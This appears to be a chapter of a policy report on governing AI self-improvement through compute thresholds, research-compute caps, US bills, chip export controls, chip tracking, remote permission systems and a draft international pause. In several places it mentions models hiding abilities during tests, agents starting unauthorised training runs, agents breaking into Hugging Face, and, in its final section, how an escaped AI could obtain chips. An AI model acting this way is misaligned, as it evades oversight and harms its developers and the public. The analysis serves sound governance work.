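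The EU Act lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

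As a threshold falls, it covers more developers, many of them harmless. The state laws avoid most of this by covering only developers that also have $500 million in revenue. This protects small firms, but it leaves out a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet, even though it could devote all its chips to self-improvement.

Testing what a model can do avoids erosion altogether. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan proposes measuring a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and the share of AI development that AI does. He would combine these measures with independent evaluators who can see the company's internal processes. Pretraining loss alone would not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

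Capability tests come late, however. By the time a model fails one, someone could steal its weights, and the company has paid for the run and wants to use the result. A model might also hide an ability during testing. Training compute is still useful for deciding, before a run begins, which developers have to prepare for tests and let evaluators in, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the finished model is safe.

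Another approach would limit a company's total research compute, which would cover the thousands of experiments that a per-run threshold misses. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their chips, that auditors check the figures, and that companies move chips from capabilities research to customers and safety. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

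Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% would leave 23% of the original research compute. In Greenblatt's model, where compute has an exponent of 0.45, methods would then improve about half as fast if research labour stayed the same. If the cap also cut the inference used for AI labour, and agents did all the work, progress would fall to about 23% of its former speed. But a cap on the share allows more research compute as the company buys more chips. If the company's total compute grew fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's spending has, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, close to the original 64%.

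Companies would also have a strong reason to relabel their research. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database in which a company logs every workload, including its internal inference, along with the chips, user, model and data involved. They concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic version, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

The hardest part may be deciding what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up this research. The safest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that a company with a cap on capabilities research can still use its other chips for safety research and for customers, whose access spreads knowledge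 of what the models can do. They also treat anything that uses very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable while progress depends on large numbers of experiments, but it would miss an agent that found a much better method with a few small ones.

### Where federal proposals would let the government refuse

In December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI, and Anthropic had been circulating a fourth. None was law.

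| Proposal | Who would test the models | Where the government could say no |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | When it finds a model dangerous, without a general approval step |
| MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Before each release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before release; it could also limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development |
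| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | On release or use, but only if the model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that all three congressional proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. It began in July as a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes that version as uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, with duties that depend on a developer's size.

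Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. If officials were undecided or short of staff, their inaction would hold up the release, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would let the release go ahead. Hashim and colleagues think this licensing requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies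 could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the government would have to prove its case in court. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The requirement of an imminent risk is especially poorly suited to self-improvement, because a model that doubles the speed of research may be harmless by itself, and the danger may come from a successor three generations later. By the time a court could call the risk imminent, several opportunities to intervene would have passed.

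The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four written with self-improvement in mind. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast capabilities or inputs grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs could also be the legal basis for a cap like Larsen and Dean's.

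Most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the delayed measures would apply from July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, it would be nearly 15 times as high by then, so any compute threshold in the text would be badly out of date before the rules applied.

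### Why release is too late

Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale. If the MONITOR Act had been in force all year, Anthropic could have trained all three and used them to develop their successors without asking anyone, because there was no release for the government to approve.

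Suppose a company finishes model A in January and uses it to build B by April, then uses B to build C by July. The company applies to release C, and the government refuses. Customers can't use C, but the company is already using it to build D. The refusal would slow this cycle only if the company ran short of money for chips, which it could probably avoid by continuing to sell A.

Strict approval of releases could widen the gap between the models a company has and those the public knows about. If a release licence takes months to get and internal use needs no licence, the company has a reason to keep its best models for its own research and submit only weaker ones, so regulators would learn about the strongest models last.

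To affect the self-improvement loop, the government has to be able to withhold approval before staff and agents begin ordinary work with a new model. A law would have to separate testing a model from using it, since evaluators cannot judge a model that nobody is allowed to run. It could permit tests in an isolated environment and require approval before the model gets access to the company's code or research cluster. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could find a problem before a model starts work on its successor, but Hashim and colleagues describe the commerce secretary's ordinary power as blocking release. Unless the final text extends that power to internal use, the government would need an emergency order or the company's agreement to keep the model from starting that work.

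## Control of chips and cloud computing

Laws on AI models mostly rely on developers to report what they are training. Governments can also regulate the chips, because a company needs them to build a successor model whether or not it plans to release it.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) sets out the early case for governing AI through computing power. A large training run often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders have a good chance of noticing it. Chips are physical objects, and their owner can keep others from using them. Computing power is easy to measure and report. A few firms dominate the hardest steps in making the chips, so a government that can influence those firms can influence the whole supply.

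Chips are much easier to control than data or ideas. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and it stops working when someone cuts the power or the cooling. But a company that has copied a dataset, learned a method or stolen a model's weights can keep using them even if the original owner objects.

As of December 2026, this argument still fits very large training runs, but fits the rest of AI research less well. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and agents run many small experiments that outsiders would struggle to identify. Smugglers have also moved chips in bulk. But chips have become more important as a point of control, because the self-improvement loop will still need them after AI has taken over the research labour.

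Export licences are already in force. Customer and location checks are partly in place, while chips that stop working without renewed permission are still a proposal.

| Control | Who acts | What they check | What happens on refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The government of the country that controls the technology | Destination, owner and planned use of the chips | The seller may not ship them | Smuggling, and chips already abroad |
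| Customer check | The cloud provider, often under government rules | Who the customer is, and sometimes what it runs | The customer cannot rent chips, or loses access | Front companies, and work whose purpose is hard to see |
| Location check | A chip designer, exporter or trusted third party | Where each chip is | Investigators get a lead, but the chip keeps working | Chips that stay offline |
| Renewed authorisation | Whoever can issue the permission | How much computing the chips have done and what the owner wants to do next | The chips stop | Tampering, and the power it gives to the issuer |

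### Export licences and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on export licences. For years its rules covered buying a chip but not renting one. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that export regulations did not apply to computing capacity provided through the cloud.

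According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not receive the chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre.

A new rule closed part of this gap on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. The threshold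 is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that share work as one. Ten unconnected data centres could therefore each rent 750 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. A customer renting from all ten could not easily combine the chips for one big training run, but it could run separate experiments at each site. At the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100, those experiments would total nearly 10^26 operations a year.

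*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that the rule does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The rule also introduces licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

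Export rules apply when a chip leaves the United States or changes hands abroad, so they do not cover chips that stay in the country. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in data centres in the United States. This is a gap in the export controls, but the hardware stays where American officials could reach it.

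Chips already abroad are harder to control. The May guidance did not make data centres stop using their chips or cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). The November rule is stricter. It covers later changes in how an owner uses the chips, even if that owner took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat affects future deliveries, while installed chips keep running. It should work on an operator that wants to expand, but less well on one that already has all the chips it needs.

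The rule may still slow some developers considerably. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. An export licence affects which countries can run the loop at full speed, but it places no comparable limit on American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

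### Checking who rents the chips and why

Renting gives a supplier more control than selling, because the supplier keeps the machine and can cut off the customer at any time. The supplier has to know who the customer is to use that control well.

American rules already require some of this. In January 2026 BIS relaxed its licensing policy for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but attached conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the computing power exported may not exceed half of what goes to American customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also describe the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, the identity checks meant to keep military and other forbidden users from getting remote access. The Federal Register notice requires the applicant to list remote users that are located in, or have owners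 in, China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. It also requires an independent laboratory to test what each shipment of chips can do.

Identity checks have the same two weaknesses as banks' checks for money laundering. The company doing the checking earns money from the customers it is supposed to turn away, and a determined customer can hide behind a front company or a reseller. Chinese developers already use chains of resellers to access American models and could use similar chains to obtain chips.

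Checking what a customer does is harder still. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it should notice a training run that uses 29,000 chips. But it would struggle to tell an eight-chip experiment on a better training method from thousands of ordinary jobs, especially because customers expect it not to look at their code and data. The companies with the most advanced self-improvement loops would pass any identity check, so to slow those loops, a provider would need a rule about what its best-known customers may do.

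### Finding out where chips are

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), by Tavenner and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If they were all as fast as an H100, they could in principle perform about 15 training runs at once, each using 10^26 operations and lasting 100 days. The estimate is very uncertain, because researchers have to infer the total from the more than ten smuggling schemes that investigators have uncovered.

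American companies design most AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026).

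The most promising way to find missing chips is to measure how long they take to reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A smuggler can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

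CSET compared timed signals with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation. Only timed signals and physical inspections met its standards, which included accuracy and security. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, and that inspectors follow up on suspicious results. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

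An obvious way to evade location checks is to keep a smuggled chip off the public network so that it never responds. Chips that are broken or in storage do not respond either, so someone has to investigate. The checks also come too late to prevent diversion, and they do not disable the chips. They would mainly give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive.

Congress may soon require chip tracking. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the House's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act on December 8, along with two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor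 of one of the bills, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), and Nvidia did not comment.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, finds two weaknesses in the version of the act that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and it could choose "periodic" inspections as that mechanism. A company that knows roughly when the inspectors are coming can move the chips. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving unannounced or at short notice.

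### Chips that need renewed permission

Anthony Aguirre, a scientist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a control that acts on chips while they are running. *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to his essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes how it could work. Chips in a fast-connected cluster capable of more than 10^18 operations a second (about 1,000 H100s at their rated speed) would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The cluster would report the computation it had done and request permission to do more.

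This works much like a prepaid electricity meter. The governor might grant enough permission for a week of ordinary work. If the owner then started a much larger job, the permission would run out early and the chips would stop until the governor approved more. Nobody would have to find the data centre or send inspectors, because the chips would not run without permission.

In Aguirre's example, the American government would first ask companies to hold off on training runs above 10^27 operations. Within about a year, companies would register runs above 10^25, and hardware makers would add the permission system. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would later set the limits and could lower them as methods improved. The example also caps the computation used to run a model at 10^20 operations a second.

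These caps seem generous compared with what companies do now. The training cap is ten times the threshold in California's law, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 below that threshold. The cap on running models would allow more than a million agents, if each used a model with 450 billion active weights and wrote 100 tokens a second. A company could automate all its research without exceeding either cap.

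Aguirre's counting method makes the training cap much tighter. He includes every computation that could have affected the finished model, such as the training of an older model that wrote data for it, back to the point where "a human has provided a significant change to the input". Models that people try and then discard on their own judgment do not count, which seems to imply that they would count if an AI made the choice.

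Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations for a final run and nine times as much for the research behind it, the proportion that Denain and Wu's figures imply for OpenAI. While people choose among the experiments, the official total could stay close to 10^26. If AI systems made all the choices, the total would be 10^27, and the company would reach the cap with its first fully automated model. Each later model's total would also include the computation used for the models that built it. The limit would therefore tighten as people did less of the work, and no existing law has a limit that works this way. But the limit depends on what counts as a "significant change", and a company would have a strong incentive to have an employee make a small edit and call it significant.

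The technology is not ready for this. Aguirre thinks software and firmware updates could add many of the requirements to existing chips, but that a robust system would need changes to later generations of hardware. Owners have the chips in their own buildings and plenty of time to look for a way around the lock. The governor would also have to know what it was approving. It couldn't tell from a report that a cluster performed 10^22 operations whether they served customers or tested a new training method. If it automatically approved every request below some amount, developers would have standing permission again.

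### MIRI's draft agreement

The strictest detailed proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using current AI systems.

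| | Aguirre's example | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^27 operations | Above 10^24 operations |
| Duties below the ban | Registration above 10^25 | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 |
| Running models | Up to 10^20 operations a second | Allowed for existing models, with checks on the chips |
| Large groups of chips | Remote permission for about 1,000 H100s or more | Only in monitored facilities, if larger than 16 H100s |
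| Research | No separate ban | Ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification |

MIRI's limit on training is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so MIRI's agreement would have forbidden it. A data centre just below the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 could do that much computing for Chinese customers in about five months.

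The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to address hidden and divided work. By the same calculation as before, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and nearly five years to reach the threshold for the ban. Someone could hide many such groups in different places, but they would work much less well than one large cluster because chips training a single model must constantly exchange data.

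Small groups of chips are much more useful for experiments, which can run separately. Better methods would also let developers do more within the limits. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training, drawing on experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. This answers the objection in principle, but the restrictions on research would be hard to enforce, since a new training method can fit in a short text file and an AI agent can test it on a handful of chips.

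They thought the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, though later advances could weaken it. They wanted it in force before AI could automate AI research. That has become harder because AI agents now do most of the execution at the leading companies.

### What verifying a pause would take

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

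The company also warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". This is compatible with the point by Sastry and colleagues that large-scale computing is detectable. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and grid operators know how much power it draws, but photographs and power readings don't show what the chips are computing. Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a cluster that answers customers' questions can also be used to train a successor model. Anyone who secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead.

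Large training runs are also hard to hide because they use so much power. If each chip and its cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, a run on 29,000 chips needs some 40 megawatts. But the 289 chips that could reach 10^24 operations in 100 days need only 0.4 megawatts, about as much as a large supermarket.

Verification would have to begin with finding the chips. Scher and colleagues propose doing this through a combination of sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Devices built into the chips might eventually do this without revealing a company's secrets, but at first inspectors would need continuing physical access.

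Even a reliable test of that kind could miss the self-improvement loop, because a data centre that only runs finished models may be full of agents designing the next one. During a pause, these agents could improve their own harnesses and collect ideas to use afterwards. Verifying that this had stopped would require examining what the agents were working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

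There may not be time to build all this. Anthropic points out that the inspection systems behind treaties such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to develop. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the lack of time as one of the main obstacles to AI arms control. The think tank IFP recommends that the American government speed up work on verification technology and that intelligence agencies get better at analysing foreign AI development. Both would be useful even without a treaty, because a government must be able to check the other side's compliance before it can offer a credible deal.

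The British government is trying to start with principles. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
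- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026).

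The announcement sets no limits on chips or training and does not describe a pause. Its first guardrail is the most relevant part, because people can step in only if they have a way to stop the system. Countries could agree to the wording without deciding who would have that ability. The compact could still help if it gave independent experts regular access to the companies, because inspectors would need the same access to verify stricter rules.

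### Rival states and the power of the switch

A country that restrains only its own companies may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to get most others to join by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, with sanctions as a last resort.

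American export controls can lengthen American companies' lead, which would give them more room to slow down. But the controls also make an agreement harder to reach, because they are meant to deny China computing power, while MIRI's plan needs China as a partner that lets inspectors into its data centres. A country that expects to be cut off has good reason to build its own chip industry. Once it succeeds, other countries can no longer control its access to chips through the firms that now dominate the supply chain. Scher and colleagues expect the supply chain's bottlenecks to loosen the longer an agreement takes.

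If the controls did work, they would give great power to whoever ran them. The agency behind a remote governor could shut down a company that had criticised the government, or demand favours in return for permission. MIRI's agreement would have an Executive Council that began with only the United States and China, and the rest of the world would not choose to trust either with every large computer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian control and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They reply that the risk of authoritarian control is greater on the current path, since advanced AI could itself support mass surveillance and extreme concentrations of power. They accept the other drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

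That reply convinces only people who think superintelligence is close and very dangerous. Others can reasonably ask for safeguards first. A high threshold would exempt ordinary computers. The system could require several countries or institutions to agree before refusing permission, and courts could review each refusal. But each additional party that must agree makes it slower to stop a dangerous run.

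Recent American policy suggests how stable such a system might be. The Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce them. BIS made some sales to China easier in January 2026 and restricted remote access in November. Countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions and other penalties under the November rule. So far, each change has mostly affected future shipments and contracts, but with a remote switch, a change of policy could stop machines that hospitals, banks and whole countries were already using.

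Location checks are much less dangerous in this respect because they only report where a chip is. For the same reason, they could not stop a training run.

### What this means for an AI system

These controls apply to companies and states, and affect an AI system only because it runs on machines that someone else controls. An agent working for a licensed developer on approved chips can retrain part of itself overnight without breaching any export rule. Its request to a remote governor would carry the company's credentials, just as an engineer's would.

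The developer is better placed to notice. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies have robust tools for detecting internal agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting training runs without authorisation. An outside control on chips could support this internal check by giving the company records to compare with its own. If the governor reported more computing than the company's staff knew about, they would have reason to investigate.

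An AI system that had escaped its developer would still need chips. To rent them, it would need money and an account, and an identity check might stop it. It could also use somebody else's account or break into a cluster, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even MIRI's limit would allow a large model to run unmonitored, since sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. Training a more capable successor on those chips would be very slow, so the system would have to take over far more machines, whose owners might notice.

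A remote governor's lock would also have to withstand AI systems that are very good at finding flaws in software. Cutting the power to a building avoids that problem, but only works if someone notices in time and knows which building to cut off.
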